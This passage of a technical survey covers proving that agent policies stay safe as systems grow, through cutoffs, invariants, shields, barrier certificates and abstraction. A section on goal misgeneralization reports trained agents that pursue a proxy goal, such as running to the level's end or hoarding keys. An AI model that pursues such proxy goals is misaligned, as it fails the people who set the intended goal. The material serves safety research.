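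Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems*, found a condition under which the cutoff doesn't depend on how many states an agent has. They consider identical agents that interact through a shared environment, and illustrate the method with trains that pass through a narrow tunnel. Each train is waiting, in the tunnel, or away, and the signal is green or red. A train can enter only on green. The signal turns red when the train enters and green again when it leaves. A train that is away can return to waiting without involving the signal.

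The condition is that the environment template (here, the signal) simulates the agent template (the train). To verify this, we match states of the train with states of the signal, beginning with their initial states. If a train can take a shared action, perhaps after some private moves, the signal must allow that action in the matched state, and the resulting states must also match. We can match "waiting" and "away" with green, and "in the tunnel" with red. A waiting train may enter, which green allows, and a train in the tunnel may leave, which red allows.

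If this condition holds, checking max(2, m) agents is enough for properties that mention m agents. The signal always returns to green before a different train can use it, so if we delete everything that trains 3 to 80 do from a run with eighty trains, the signal still has the right colour for each remaining move. The result is a possible run with two trains. If trains 1 and 2 collide in the large system, they therefore also collide in the small one. Conversely, an additional train can copy what train 1 does, so larger systems can reproduce the behaviour of smaller ones.

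Kouvaros and Lomuscio checked the property that whenever a train is in the tunnel, it knows that no other train is. In their logic, a train "knows" something if it is true in every reachable situation where the train's own state is the same. The property mentions two trains, so the cutoff is 2. With n trains, there are 2ⁿ states in which the tunnel is empty and n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ in which one train is inside, for a total of 8 states with two trains and about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ with sixty. The ordinary model checker took 128 seconds for forty trains and 1,317 seconds for sixty, and did not finish within an hour for eighty. The cutoff method took less than a tenth of a second and covered any number of trains.

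In *Cutoff Techniques in the Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2014), Kouvaros and Lomuscio point out that the result relies on each environment action being possible in exactly one state of the environment template. The properties also can't refer to the next step, because a property that can refer to individual steps can be used to count the agents, which makes the verification problem undecidable.

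### Systems that count their agents

A system's behavior can sometimes depend on its exact number of agents, even when the property language can't count them. Kouvaros and Lomuscio give an example with only three agent states and two environment states. It works like a gate that a robot can open only by permanently jamming itself into the mechanism. Another robot can then pass through and return to the start, but the gate locks behind it. Each passage uses up one robot, so with n robots, no robot can pass more than n − 1 times.

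The property "no robot passes ten times" therefore holds for up to ten robots and fails for eleven, while "no robot passes a hundred times" first fails at 101 robots. Each property has its own cutoff, but no single cutoff works for all of them. The simulation condition correctly excludes this system, because a robot at the start might try to pass when the gate in the matched state is locked.

A property can also alternate between true and false as the system grows. Horn and Sangnier (2020), in *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks*, studied whether all processes in a network can reach a final state when processes change state by meeting in pairs. In one of their examples, they can do so in every network with at least three processes. With one transition removed from the program, they can do so only if the number of processes is odd, because one process finishes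 with a leader and the rest finish in pairs. Someone who checked only sizes 3, 5, 7 and 9 would miss the failure at size 4.

Horn and Sangnier also showed that an algorithm can decide whether such a network has a cutoff for this property. If the network has a leader, the worst-case run time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

### Cutoffs and inductive invariants

Namjoshi showed that proving a cutoff for a safety property amounts to finding a parameterized inductive invariant. An inductive invariant is a condition that is true at the start and preserved by every step, so it is always true. To prove a safety property, the condition must also rule out every bad state. "Parameterized" means that the condition is stated for a general size n and works for every n.

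Suppose we repair the counter in the corridor with the ledge so that it stays at k instead of wrapping around, where k is at least 1. "The agent hasn't fallen" is now true for corridors of every length, but it isn't inductive, because it is also true of an agent in cell 5 with the counter at 0, which falls at the next step. That situation never occurs, but the condition doesn't exclude it. We can exclude it by strengthening the condition to "the agent hasn't fallen, and if it has left the ledge, the counter isn't at 0."

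- **Start.** The agent is on the ledge and hasn't fallen, so the condition holds.
- **First step.** The agent steps left into the corridor and the counter goes to 1, so the condition still holds.
- **Later steps.** The counter isn't at 0, so the policy is to step forward and the agent doesn't fall. The counter then goes up or stays at k, and in neither case does it return to 0.

This argument doesn't depend on the corridor's length, so it proves that the agent never falls in any corridor. The same argument fails at the last step for the original counter, which can go from k to 0 while the agent is still inside. By attempting the proof, we find the bug after examining a single kind of step, even if the shortest corridor that fails has 65,536 cells.

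Invariants work in a similar way for several agents. In one of Namjoshi's examples, any number of processes share a flag that keeps them from executing a part of the program, called the critical section, at the same time. A process can enter only if the flag is up, and it takes the flag down as it enters and puts it back up when it finishes. The invariant is that if a process has entered and not yet finished, the flag is down and no other process is inside. "No two processes are in the critical section" isn't inductive, because it allows a state in which one process is inside and the flag is up, so a second process could enter.

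Namjoshi's theorem implies that if a safety property holds at every size, there is always a proof with a cutoff of 1. A cutoff proof has to match the states of each larger system with states of the small one, but matched states only need to agree on whether the property holds. If the property holds at every size, it holds in every reachable state, so we can match any reachable state with any other. But we can justify this matching only if we already know that the larger systems are safe. Checking size 1 is the easy part of the proof, while finding and justifying the matching is undecidable in general.

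This also explains how an exhaustive check of a small system can help even when no cutoff is known. The "invisible invariant" method, which Namjoshi credits to Pnueli, Ruah and Zuck, computes all reachable states of a small instance and derives a condition that they share from the point of view of one process. The candidate invariant is that this condition holds for every process at every size, and the method separately checks whether the candidate is inductive. For the programs it covers, a theorem reduces this check to finitely many sizes. The method has succeeded on a number of protocols, but it can fail even when a suitable invariant exists, because a condition that describes one process correctly may not be strong enough to be preserved when other processes move. Namjoshi's own method searches for conditions that are preserved, and it finds an invariant of this form whenever one exists.

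All the results so far concern whether a bad event is possible, not how probable it is, so they give no cutoff for checking that the probability of falling stays below a limit.

### Agents with neural perception

*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extended this approach to agents that contain a neural network. The network takes in the states of the agent and the environment and outputs a percept. A hand-programmed rule then determines which actions the agent may take. Each agent can detect which actions occurred in the last step, but not who took them or how many agents did. The properties cover only a fixed number of steps, because checking them over unlimited steps is undecidable for networks of this kind.

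The agents can't detect how many agents are in a state, so five in the same state have the same effect as five hundred. Kouvaros and colleagues therefore keep the m agents that the property is about and replace all the others with a single "zero-one agent", which records only whether each state is occupied. A property of the form "in every possible run, these m agents are safe after k steps" then holds at all sizes if and only if it holds both for the m agents alone and for the m agents plus the zero-one agent. The second system covers all sizes above m.

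For properties of the form "there is a possible run in which...", the method must first find the smallest ordinary system that can reproduce everything the zero-one system does within k steps. It then checks every size from m up to the size of that system.

The test used a game in which a colony needs guards. Each agent starts with 3 health points and can have at most 4. Guarding costs 2 points. Resting gains 1 point if someone else is guarding, but if nobody guards, every agent loses 3 points. An agent dies when it has no points left. Four copies of a small network, with two hidden layers of four neurons each, learned to play through reinforcement learning. The network takes the agent's health as input and estimates the value of guarding and of resting, which determines whether the agent volunteers to guard.

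The first property was that at least two agents survive in every possible run. It failed after one step, as did the version with three agents. The hand-programmed rule allows a volunteer to guard or rest, so there is always a run in which everyone rests and loses all 3 points.

The second property was that two agents can survive in at least one run. With two agents in the colony, this is possible for two steps but not for three, as we can confirm by hand. One agent has to guard first, which leaves them with 1 and 4 points. The other has to guard next, which leaves both with 2, and after the third step at least one of them is dead. With three agents, there were runs in which two survived for three, four and five steps, and the theorem extends this to every larger colony, so only the two-agent colony fails at these lengths.

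The restriction to hand-programmed action selection matters because no agent would survive if the network alone chose the action. All agents start with the same health and run the same network, so they would all do the same thing. Whatever the colony's size, they would either all rest and die at once, or all guard, drop to 1 point, and die at the next step. Some runs have survivors only because the programmed rule allows two identical volunteers to act differently.

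The checks were also slow for such a small network. Checking the first property for three agents and the zero-one agent took 2,197 seconds for five steps, and several other checks didn't finish within an hour. Checking six ordinary agents for four steps also took more than an hour, so Kouvaros and colleagues argue that a method for all sizes is necessary.

The network's only input is one agent's health, a number from 0 to 4 in a colony of any size, so a larger colony never gives it a new input. The theorem therefore doesn't have to assume that the network generalizes to larger colonies. A larger colony would give new inputs to a network that takes in the positions of all the other agents, or the number of the cell its agent is in.

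### The small-scope hypothesis

People often check small cases without a cutoff theorem, and they find many bugs this way. The small-scope hypothesis is that most bugs show up in some small case. It is well known among users of Alloy, a tool that searches software designs for errors by trying every case up to a chosen size.

For the kind of software this section has discussed, Abdulla, Haziza and Holík, in *All for the Price of Few (Parameterized Verification through View Abstraction)*, report "strong empirical evidence" that a small number of processes is often enough to reveal every kind of failure. Their benchmarks include protocols for mutual exclusion, keeping processor caches consistent and electing a leader, and they typically needed to consider only three or four processes. This is partly because the failures themselves involve few processes. For example, two processes in the same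 critical section are a violation no matter how many others there are. Namjoshi similarly describes it as common experience that the proof for a small instance contains all the cases needed for the general proof.

This is a good reason to search small cases first. If most faulty designs fail with four processes or fewer, an exhaustive search up to four will find most of the faults with little computation, and every counterexample it finds is real.

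A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all designs are faulty and that 95% of the faulty ones fail at some size up to four. Out of 1,000 designs, 525 would pass the search, and 25 of those would still be faulty. Passing would therefore reduce the chance of a fault from 50% to about 5%, which is valuable evidence but far from a proof. For a real design, we would need to know how often faults of its kind stay hidden at small sizes. Lists of known bugs are likely to underestimate this, because people mostly test small sizes, and a bug that first appears with 256 processes may never be recorded. The available evidence also comes mainly from programs written by people and may not apply to trained policies.

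Abdulla and colleagues prove safety without relying on the hypothesis. Their algorithm starts with k = 1 and searches all systems of size k for a bad state. It also computes a set containing every combination of states that k processes could be in within a system of any size, and possibly some they couldn't. If this set rules out a bad state, the algorithm has found a cutoff and the property holds at every size. Otherwise it increases k by one and tries again. To update the set, it only has to consider slightly larger systems, usually of size k + 1, because a move typically depends on at most one additional process. The algorithm finished on every benchmark they tried, but since the general problem is undecidable, there are safe systems on which it would keep increasing k forever.

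## Whether a learned policy keeps to the same rule at larger sizes

Cutoff proofs assume that each agent runs the same program however many agents there are. For a trained network, Premise 4 of the extension argument requires the network to keep acting the same way in larger environments. It may not do so, because it has no written rule. In some published experiments, policies trained in small environments worked just as well after very large increases in size, but in others they failed after modest increases.

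### Inputs that small environments never produce

Suppose an agent walks along a corridor of numbered cells, and a network receives the number c of its current cell. The agent steps forward if the network's output is positive, and otherwise steps sideways and falls. One network outputs 1 for every cell. Another computes 1 − 2 × max(0, c − 10). In cells 1 to 10, the second network's only neuron, max(0, c − 10), is 0, so the network also outputs 1. In cell 11, it outputs −1 and the agent falls.

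Both networks earn the same reward in corridors of up to ten cells, and both pass an exhaustive check there. More training on these corridors wouldn't fix the second network, because training adjusts each weight according to how changing it affects the output, and the weights of a neuron that is off for every training input have no effect on the output.

Far enough along a corridor, every neuron in such a network is permanently on or off, so the output becomes a linear function of the cell number c. If that line slopes downwards, the agent will fall in some cell, which could be the eleventh or the millionth. A finite network of this kind, given only the cell's number, can't follow some rules in every corridor, such as stepping left in every third cell, because its output can change sign only a limited number of times.

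Designers can avoid some of this by giving the network local measurements instead of a position. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) stud
ies a small wheeled robot whose network has nine inputs whatever the arena's size: seven laser distance readings and the target's direction and distance. The lasers reach one metre, so a larger arena can't produce a longer reading, but it can put the target further away than it ever was in training.

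A robot with a limited view can't distinguish situations that look the same to its sensors. Amir and colleagues trained hundreds of networks to steer such a robot to a target, and kept 780 that reached it in at least 96% of training runs. They analysed the networks' successive decisions and found that some networks could leave the robot stuck forever. In one simulation, the robot turned right, then left, then right again. Each turn restored the earlier laser readings, and a policy without memory always responds to the same readings with the same action. Adding an obstacle to the robot's left changed one reading, and the robot then reached the target. Larger arenas contain many more places where no laser detects an obstacle, so a network that works in a small room may get few useful readings in a hall.

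### Cues that coincide with the goal

A policy can also fail on familiar inputs if it has learned to follow something that merely accompanied the goal in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experimental demonstrations of this in deep reinforcement learning. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In one game, the agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

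An exhaustive check of the training levels wouldn't have found this fault. As long as the coin is at the end, an agent that runs to the end also reaches the coin, so it would pass the check whether it had learned the intended rule or the wrong one.

In another experiment, the agent had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Langosco and colleagues tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

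This experiment changed the mix of objects but not the size of the maze. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) did the same. It trained agents on 15-by-15 grids and varied the share of levels in which the true goal and the misleading cue require different behaviour. In its version of keys and chests, ordinary training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Standard training produced misgeneralizing agents until about 10% of the training levels resembled the test levels. The threshold was also about 10% when the cue was a corner where the cheese usually lay, and about 1% when the cue was a dish.

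A few such levels may not be enough. If the total reward in a level is between 0 and 1, failing completely in 1% of the levels lowers an agent's average reward by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore produce an agent with these failures. An exhaustive check of the same levels would find them, because it examines rare levels as thoroughly as common ones.

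Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods in which an adversary searches for levels with high regret, where the agent does much worse than the best possible policy. They proved that an agent within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret stays within ε of the best average reward on any mix of the levels. This guarantee is much stronger, but it covers only the levels available to the adversary. If these are all 15 by 15, the theorem doesn't apply to a 30 by 30 maze. Existing methods also don't always get close enough to the lowest worst-case regret for the theorem to apply. The best combination resisted misgeneralization whenever the training levels included any that separated the goal from the cue, but it used the exact value of the best possible reward. When the same method estimated that value from experience, it did worse than standard training in the keys and chests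 environment.

### Reusing optimal decisions from small models

Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *1–2–3–Go!*, tested directly whether decisions that are optimal at small sizes still work at large ones. Their method doesn't train a network:

1. Choose one or a few sizes of the model that are small enough to solve exactly.
2. Compute an optimal policy for each size, and record its action in every state it can reach, apart from the goal states.
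3. Combine the records and fit a decision tree to them. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is x greater than 3?", that ends in an action. The algorithm chooses the questions that best separate the recorded actions and continues until no question separates them any further. Where identical states have different recorded actions, it takes the most frequent one.
4. Use the tree as the policy for any larger size.

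The thresholds in the tree all lie within the range of the records. If x never exceeded 10 in the small models, the tree treats an x of 5,000 exactly like an x of 10. This keeps its choices from drifting at larger values, as a network's can, but it also means the tree can't respond to anything that matters only beyond that range.

The actions need names that mean the same thing at every size. In a model of philosophers who share forks around a table, if the actions are simply numbered in order, action 3 is "the first philosopher eats" when there are three philosophers but "the fourth philosopher thinks" when there are four. Azeem and colleagues therefore labelled each action with its philosopher and the line of the model it came from.

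The experiments covered 21 cases, each a combination of a model, a property and a parameter to increase. The results were near optimal in 13 of them. In two of the other eight, the tree did better than a leading method that samples policies at random and keeps the best. One or two small sizes were often enough, and building the tree usually took less than five seconds. The cases below include successes and failures.

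| Model and aim | Parameter increased | Tree built from | Tested at | Best possible | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover: maximize success | n | 1 | 21,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Shared channel: minimize the chance that some station gets through | Stations | 2 and 3 | 5 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Shared channel: maximize the chance that all stations get through | Stations | 2 and 3 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Pac-Man: minimize crashes | Time limit | 5 steps | 25 steps | 0.55 | 0.87 |
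| Pac-Man: minimize crashes | Time limit | 5 steps | 200 steps | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Rover: maximize success | A probability in the model | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

Adding stations to the shared channel also adds variables that the tree doesn't test. This does no harm if a few stations determine whether the property holds, because the tree can control those and ignore the rest. But a policy that has to get every station's message through must take all of them into account. Even with three stations, the tree scored only 0.52 on this property out of a possible 0.86. Three was one of the sizes used to build the tree, so merging the two policies into one tree must have caused some of the loss.

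Pac-Man is the most worrying case, because avoiding a crash is a safety property. A policy that is optimal for five steps can still enter positions that become fatal at step six. The best policy crashes with probability 0.55 at each of the tested time limits, so the longer game isn't inherently more dangerous. The tree matches that probability at five steps but is practically certain to crash within 200. In the last rover case, the states stay the same and only a probability changes. The tree chooses actions based only on the state, so its actions stay the same even though different ones would now be better.

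Azeem and colleagues point out that nobody can check whether the tree is optimal at the sizes for which they designed the method. A proof of optimality has to show that no other policy does better, which normally requires solving the full model with all its choices, and the method is meant for models that are too large for this. They can only extrapolate from the sizes they can solve and from whether the tree's results remain stable. The agent on the ledge, whose counter failed at length 256 after 255 successes, shows how such an extrapolation can go wrong. (There is an exception when the tree succeeds with probability 1, as it did with 34 philosophers, since no policy can beat that.)

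A safety limit is easier to check because it concerns only this one policy's behavior. The rover model with n = 55,000 was too large to solve within an hour, but Azeem and colleagues computed the tree's exact success probability in less than half a second. When the policy can be checked exhaustively at the larger size, as it was here, there is no need to argue that a result from smaller sizes extends to it.

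### When the policy carries over and its guarantee doesn't

Azeem and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that must pass through k blocks in a row. In each block, it must choose to go on and then choose to leave, and the other choices keep it where it is or send it back. Leaving the last block leads to the goal, but leaving any earlier block leads to a dead end half the time.

The tree built from the model with a single block checks only whether the agent is past the first position in its block. If so, the agent leaves, and if not, it goes on. This policy is optimal for any number of blocks, k. But the agent has to survive k − 1 coin tosses, so its chance of reaching the goal is 0.5^(k−1), which is 100% with one block, 50% with two and about 0.1% with eleven.

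A requirement that the agent reach the goal with probability at least 99% therefore holds for one block and fails for two, although the policy applies the right rule at every size. Premise 4 is true here and Premise 3 is false. The Pac-Man tree has the opposite problem, because some policy could keep the crash probability the same at the longer time limits, but the tree doesn't. A falling success rate alone doesn't show which explanation applies, so it's useful to compare the learned policy with the best possible one.

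### Learned certificates for larger teams

Some researchers train a second network alongside the policy to serve as a certificate of safety. The usual kind is a control barrier function, which assigns each situation a number h that is negative whenever there is a collision. The robots must also have controls available that keep h from falling faster than a rate that shrinks to zero as h approaches zero. In symbols, dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If h starts positive and the controller respects this condition, h can't become negative. This makes "h is at least 0" an inductive invariant for continuous motion, so the robots never collide.

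Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, proved that a single function of this kind can certify teams of any size. Each agent evaluates it on the neighbours within its sensing range. The function is a graph neural network that applies the same calculation to each neighbour and combines the results, so it accepts any number of neighbours. They trained with 8 agents and tested with more than 1,000. In environments with obstacles, they trained with 8 obstacles and tested with up to 128. The success rate was over 95% in crowded two-dimensional environments and over 55% in complex environments where the agents, such as small drones, had nonlinear dynamics. An earlier version's rates were about 20% and less than 10%. Agents have to reach their goals as well as avoid collisions, so some failures may not be crashes, but these rates are far from what one would expect if the certificate were valid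 and the controller always satisfied it.

The theorem assumes that h satisfies the condition, but training doesn't establish that it does. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), which describes the earlier version, has the same gap. Its theorem assumes a valid barrier function, while the training only minimizes a penalty calculated from data. The penalty can be small even if the function violates the condition in situations that the data didn't include. In the extension argument, the theorem establishes Premise 3 for every team size, but Premise 4 still depends on the network.

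In *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning*, Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained a graph-network controller with eight agents and report that it generalizes to hundreds and even thousands. They argue that earlier controllers of this type looked only one step ahead, which let agents get too close to each other and then block one another or collide in dense traffic. Their barrier function uses only a fixed number of the nearest agents and obstacles, and if there are fewer, they fill the empty places with a constant.

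With local inputs like these, density can matter more than the number of agents. If the space grows in proportion to the team, most agents in a team of a thousand have about as many neighbours as they would in a team of eight. If the space stays the same, agents encounter larger crowds than they could in training, where a team of eight gives each agent at most seven neighbours. A result for a thousand well-spaced drones is therefore weak evidence about how fifty drones would behave in one room.

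*A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) proves that an exact barrier guarantees each aircraft a minimum time margin against a pursuer that follows an assumed rule. The controller, however, uses a neural network's estimate of this margin, which can be too high or too low, and the paper states explicitly that the guarantee doesn't transfer to the learned version. The guarantee would hold if the estimate were never too high, because the true margin would then be sufficient whenever the estimated one was. The paper proposes training the network under this constraint, which would make the aircraft fly more cautiously, but someone would still have to prove that the network satisfies it for every input. In long simulations without an adversary, the learned version had a collision rate of the same order as an exact barrier based on distance.

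In their 2023 survey *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues rate learned certificates as offering safety guarantees in theory but not in practice. Several of them have worked on this approach themselves, in GCBF+.

### Putting a guard in front of the network

The network doesn't have to be proven safe if a shield can block its unsafe actions. A shield either checks the network's choice at every step and replaces any unsafe action, or removes the unsafe actions before the network chooses. Premise 4 is then a claim about the shield, which can be a short rule that people can read and prove things about. Shielding seems to be the best answer to the doubts about learned policies, and Garg and colleagues rate it as offering guarantees in practice as well as in theory.

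*Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes how to compute a shield from a safety property and a model of the environment. The computation treats the agent and the environment as opponents in a game, which the environment wins if it can force a violation. Suppose a robot drives along a track that ends at a wall. Its state is its speed (0, 1 or 2) and the number of free cells ahead. At each step, it can change its speed by at most one, and then it moves as many cells as its new speed.

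1. Start with all the states in which the robot hasn't crashed.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead to a crash or to a removed state. At speed 2 with no free cells ahead, the robot can only slow to speed 1, so it hits the wall, and this state has to go.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove. On the track, this happens straight away, because the robot can still brake in time from every other state.
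4. In each remaining state, allow all the actions that are certain to lead to another remaining state.

The resulting shield allows speed 1 if at least one cell is free and speed 2 if at least three are. With only two free cells, speed 2 would bring the robot to the wall too fast to stop. Every remaining state has at least one allowed action, and allowed actions always keep the robot within the remaining states, so it can't crash whatever the network outputs. The rule depends on at most three cells, so it is valid for a track of any length, and we can verify it by checking a few cases.

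### When a shield's rule is local

The rule for the track is local because the robot can always brake to a stop and is safe once it has stopped. On the grid, a moving hazard can run into an agent that is standing still, so the agent's escape may depend on hazards several cells away. One additional hazard can block the last way out, so a shield computed with two hazards would not guarantee safety with three.

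Garg and colleagues distinguish between safety properties that each robot can check from its own state, such as keeping clear of obstacles, and properties of the whole team, such as staying connected by radio. Suppose a robot is in contact with exactly two others. If the team forms a ring, it stays connected when any one link breaks, but if it forms a chain, breaking either of this robot's links splits the team. The robot's immediate surroundings look the same in both cases, so no rule based only on those surroundings can allow every safe move and forbid every unsafe one. A rule against breaking any link would be safe at every team size, but it would also forbid many harmless moves.

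Avoiding collisions between robots is also a property of the team, although a shield can enforce it pair by pair. Zhang and colleagues warn that the pairwise rules may then contradict each other. If a robot has a neighbour on each side, one rule might require it to move left and the other to move right. The robot would then have no permitted action within the limits of its motors, even though each rule can be sound for two robots.

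If the environment involves chance, the agent may have no action that is certain to be safe. A probabilistic shield blocks an action if the probability of staying safe afterwards is below some threshold. This has the same problem as the corridor in the first section. Suppose the threshold is 99%, and the agent can repeatedly choose between a safe route and a shortcut with a 0.5% risk. The shield allows the shortcut each time, since the agent could take the safe route from then on. After three shortcuts, the total risk is already about 1.5%, and after a hundred it is about 39%.

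### Why precomputed shields have stayed small

Computing a shield in advance means analysing every action in every reachable state and storing the results. Könighofer and colleagues note that this takes too long and needs too much storage in large environments, and that it is impossible if the environment is partly unknown. It is in one respect harder than checking a finished policy, because a shield must cover every action the network might output, whereas COOL-MC could leave out all the states that the bridge policy never reaches.

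Teams of agents make this worse because a central shield has to check joint actions, and ten robots with five moves each have almost ten million of those. Könighofer and colleagues describe using several shields instead, each responsible for some of the agents. They also describe a shield that works while the agent is running. Between decisions, it looks a few steps ahead and analyses the actions available at the next decision. Its computing time has no guaranteed upper limit, so it suits agents that can safely wait for an answer. Researchers who shielded agents in 31 Atari games also limited how far ahead the shields looked.

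No algorithm can compute the most permissive shield for every system with continuous motion. Researchers therefore use simpler models of the motion, or shields that also block some safe actions. If the rule is as simple as the one for the track, someone can do the proof by hand for every size, but this method depends on finding such a rule.

A shield that works at every size guarantees safety, but agents may still fail to reach their goals. *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology* (2026) combines a learned policy with a shield, a separate safety layer that overrides dangerous moves. In its tests, there were no collisions at any team size with the shield on, and many with it off. But the success rate fell from 88% to 68% as the team grew, because the first agents to arrive occupied the space around the goals and the shield kept the others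 out until they ran out of time. Zero collisions in tests isn't a proof of safety, but these results are what one would expect from a working shield around a policy that doesn't cope well with crowds.

A shield also works only if its model of the environment includes everything relevant to safety. If the model leaves out a door that can close in front of the robot, the number of free cells could drop to zero while the robot is moving at a speed of 2 that the shield allowed, and the robot would hit the door.

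## Covering many environments with one abstract model

The braking shield works on a track of any length because it only has to distinguish whether there are zero, one, two, or at least three free cells ahead. An abstract model uses the same idea, with each state standing for many states of the original. If one abstract model covers every environment in a family, a single exhaustive check of it can prove that all of them are safe. With a learned policy, this also requires proving how the network acts in every situation that an abstract state stands for. Researchers have produced such proofs for small networks, mostly in environments of one fixed size and over short periods.

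### What the abstract model has to reproduce

An abstract model can only support a safety proof if a simulation relation connects it to the original. This is a matching between the states of the two models that meets three conditions:

- **Start.** Every starting state of the original matches some starting state of the abstract model.
- **Steps.** If s matches a, and the original can go from s to s′ in one step, then the abstract model can go from a to some a′ that matches s′.
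- **Bad states.** An abstract state that matches a bad state is also bad.

The usual way to get such a relation is to group the original states and treat each group as one abstract state. The abstract model has a step from group A to group B whenever at least one state in A has a step into B, so the second condition holds automatically.

Under these conditions, if no bad state is reachable in the abstract model, none is reachable in the original. Suppose the original has a run s₀, s₁, …, sₖ that ends in a bad state. The first condition provides an abstract starting state a₀ that matches s₀. Applying the second condition k times gives an abstract run a₀, a₁, …, aₖ that matches the original run state by state. Since sₖ is bad, the third condition makes aₖ bad too, so the abstract model can also reach a bad state.

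A goal that is reachable in the abstract model may be unreachable in the real environment, because an abstract step may have no real counterpart from the agent's actual state. For example, suppose a solid wall blocks a corridor halfway along, and the abstract model merges all the cells between the entrance and the exit into one state. The model has a step from the entrance to this state and another from this state to the exit, so the exit is reachable in the model. In the real corridor, those two steps start on different sides of the wall, so the agent can't take one after the other. For the same reason, an abstract run that ends in a bad state doesn't prove that the real agent can fail.

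The stronger property that every run reaches the goal does carry over from the abstract model to the original, provided that real runs can't get stuck and an abstract state counts as a goal only when all of its real states do. But merging states tends to create abstract runs that loop forever, so the abstract model often lacks this property even when the original has it.

### Why a small environment is not yet an abstract model

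To support a claim about a family, the abstract model must simulate every member, including sizes that nobody has checked. A small environment usually doesn't simulate a larger one. For example, if the agent always steps forward in the corridor and we leave out the hazard, a ten-cell corridor can't simulate an eleven-cell one, because the agent takes one more step in the longer corridor. If we add a step from cell 5 to itself, the ten-cell model simulates every longer corridor, since the additional cells can all match cell 5. But the original check didn't cover this changed model, so it needs its own check.

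Once that check succeeds, there is no need to check the real ten-cell corridor. Premise 1 of the extension argument is then about the abstract model, the simulation relation is the one Premise 2 requires, and the short proof above establishes Premise 3. Premise 4 is still open, because it requires the learned policy's behavior to match the abstract model's assumptions at every size.

A corridor with a drop beyond each end shows what this involves. It has n cells, where n is at least 2, and an agent walks back and forth in it. The policy turns back at both ends and may do anything in between. We merge all the cells away from the edges:

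| Abstract state | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Left end | Step right | Middle, right end |
| Middle | Either | Left end, middle, right end |
| Right end | Step left | Middle, left end |

None of these steps leads off an edge, so the agent never falls in a corridor of any length.

This conclusion requires a proof that the network turns back at every edge. If the network receives only the readings of two sensors, which detect a drop on the left or right, then the left end, the middle and the right end each produce one combination of readings, whatever the length. Evaluating the network on the two combinations for the ends therefore shows whether it turns back at the edges of every environment in the family.

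If the inputs are the cell number and the length, the right-hand ends produce an infinite sequence of inputs, (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and so on. It can still be possible to prove that the agent turns back at all of them. Let f(n) be the network's score for stepping left minus its score for stepping right in the last cell of a corridor of length n. If the neurons all compute max(0, z), the graph of f consists of finitely many straight pieces, the last of which goes on forever. The agent turns back at every right-hand end if f is positive at each whole number on the earlier pieces, and the last piece starts above zero and doesn't slope downwards. Checking every length from 2 to 100 would give only 99 values of f and might not reach the last piece.

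### What merging forgets

The 0.1% hazard in each cell is harder to handle. Suppose again that the agent always steps forward, and that all the cells are merged into one abstract state. At each step, the agent falls with probability 0.001. Otherwise it is either still in the corridor or has got across, depending on which cell it was in, but the abstract model doesn't record the cell. The model checker therefore allows either outcome at each step and takes the worst case, in which the agent never gets across. The probability x of eventually falling then satisfies x = 0.001 + 0.999x, so x = 1.

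This bound is valid for every corridor length, but it is useless. A better abstraction wouldn't help, because the true probability, 1 − 0.999ⁿ, approaches 1 as corridors get longer, so no bound below 1 holds for every length.

Changing the property to cover only the first k steps does help. With a step counter that stops at k, the abstract model bounds the probability of falling within those steps at 1 − 0.999ᵏ. For k = 10, that is 0.996% in a corridor of any length. To bound the total risk in a corridor of a particular length, the abstract model would have to track the agent's progress, so its size would again grow with the corridor.

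### Finding the right groups by refinement

People rarely know in advance which states they can safely merge. Counterexample-guided refinement starts with a coarse abstraction and splits its states as needed:

1. Check the abstract model. If it can't reach a bad state, the original is safe.
2. Otherwise, take an abstract run that ends in a bad state and try to reproduce it in the original.
3. If this succeeds, the original has a real failure.
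4. If it doesn't, the counterexample is spurious. Find the abstract state where the real run gets stuck, and split it so that the real states the run can reach are separate from those that have the next step. Then return to step 1.

In the corridor with the wall, suppose there is an open shaft at the exit, so reaching the exit is bad. The first abstract model merges cells on both sides of the wall into one state, so it has a run from the entrance through that state to the exit. A real run can't reach the exit because it gets stuck on the near side of the wall, and the step to the exit starts on the far side. Splitting the merged state at the wall removes the counterexample, and the second check succeeds.

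Refinement may also go on forever. Suppose an agent walks any number of steps away from a ledge, counting them. On the way back, it subtracts one from the count at each step and stops at 0. One more step would take it over the ledge, but it never falls because its distance from the ledge, p, always equals its count, c.

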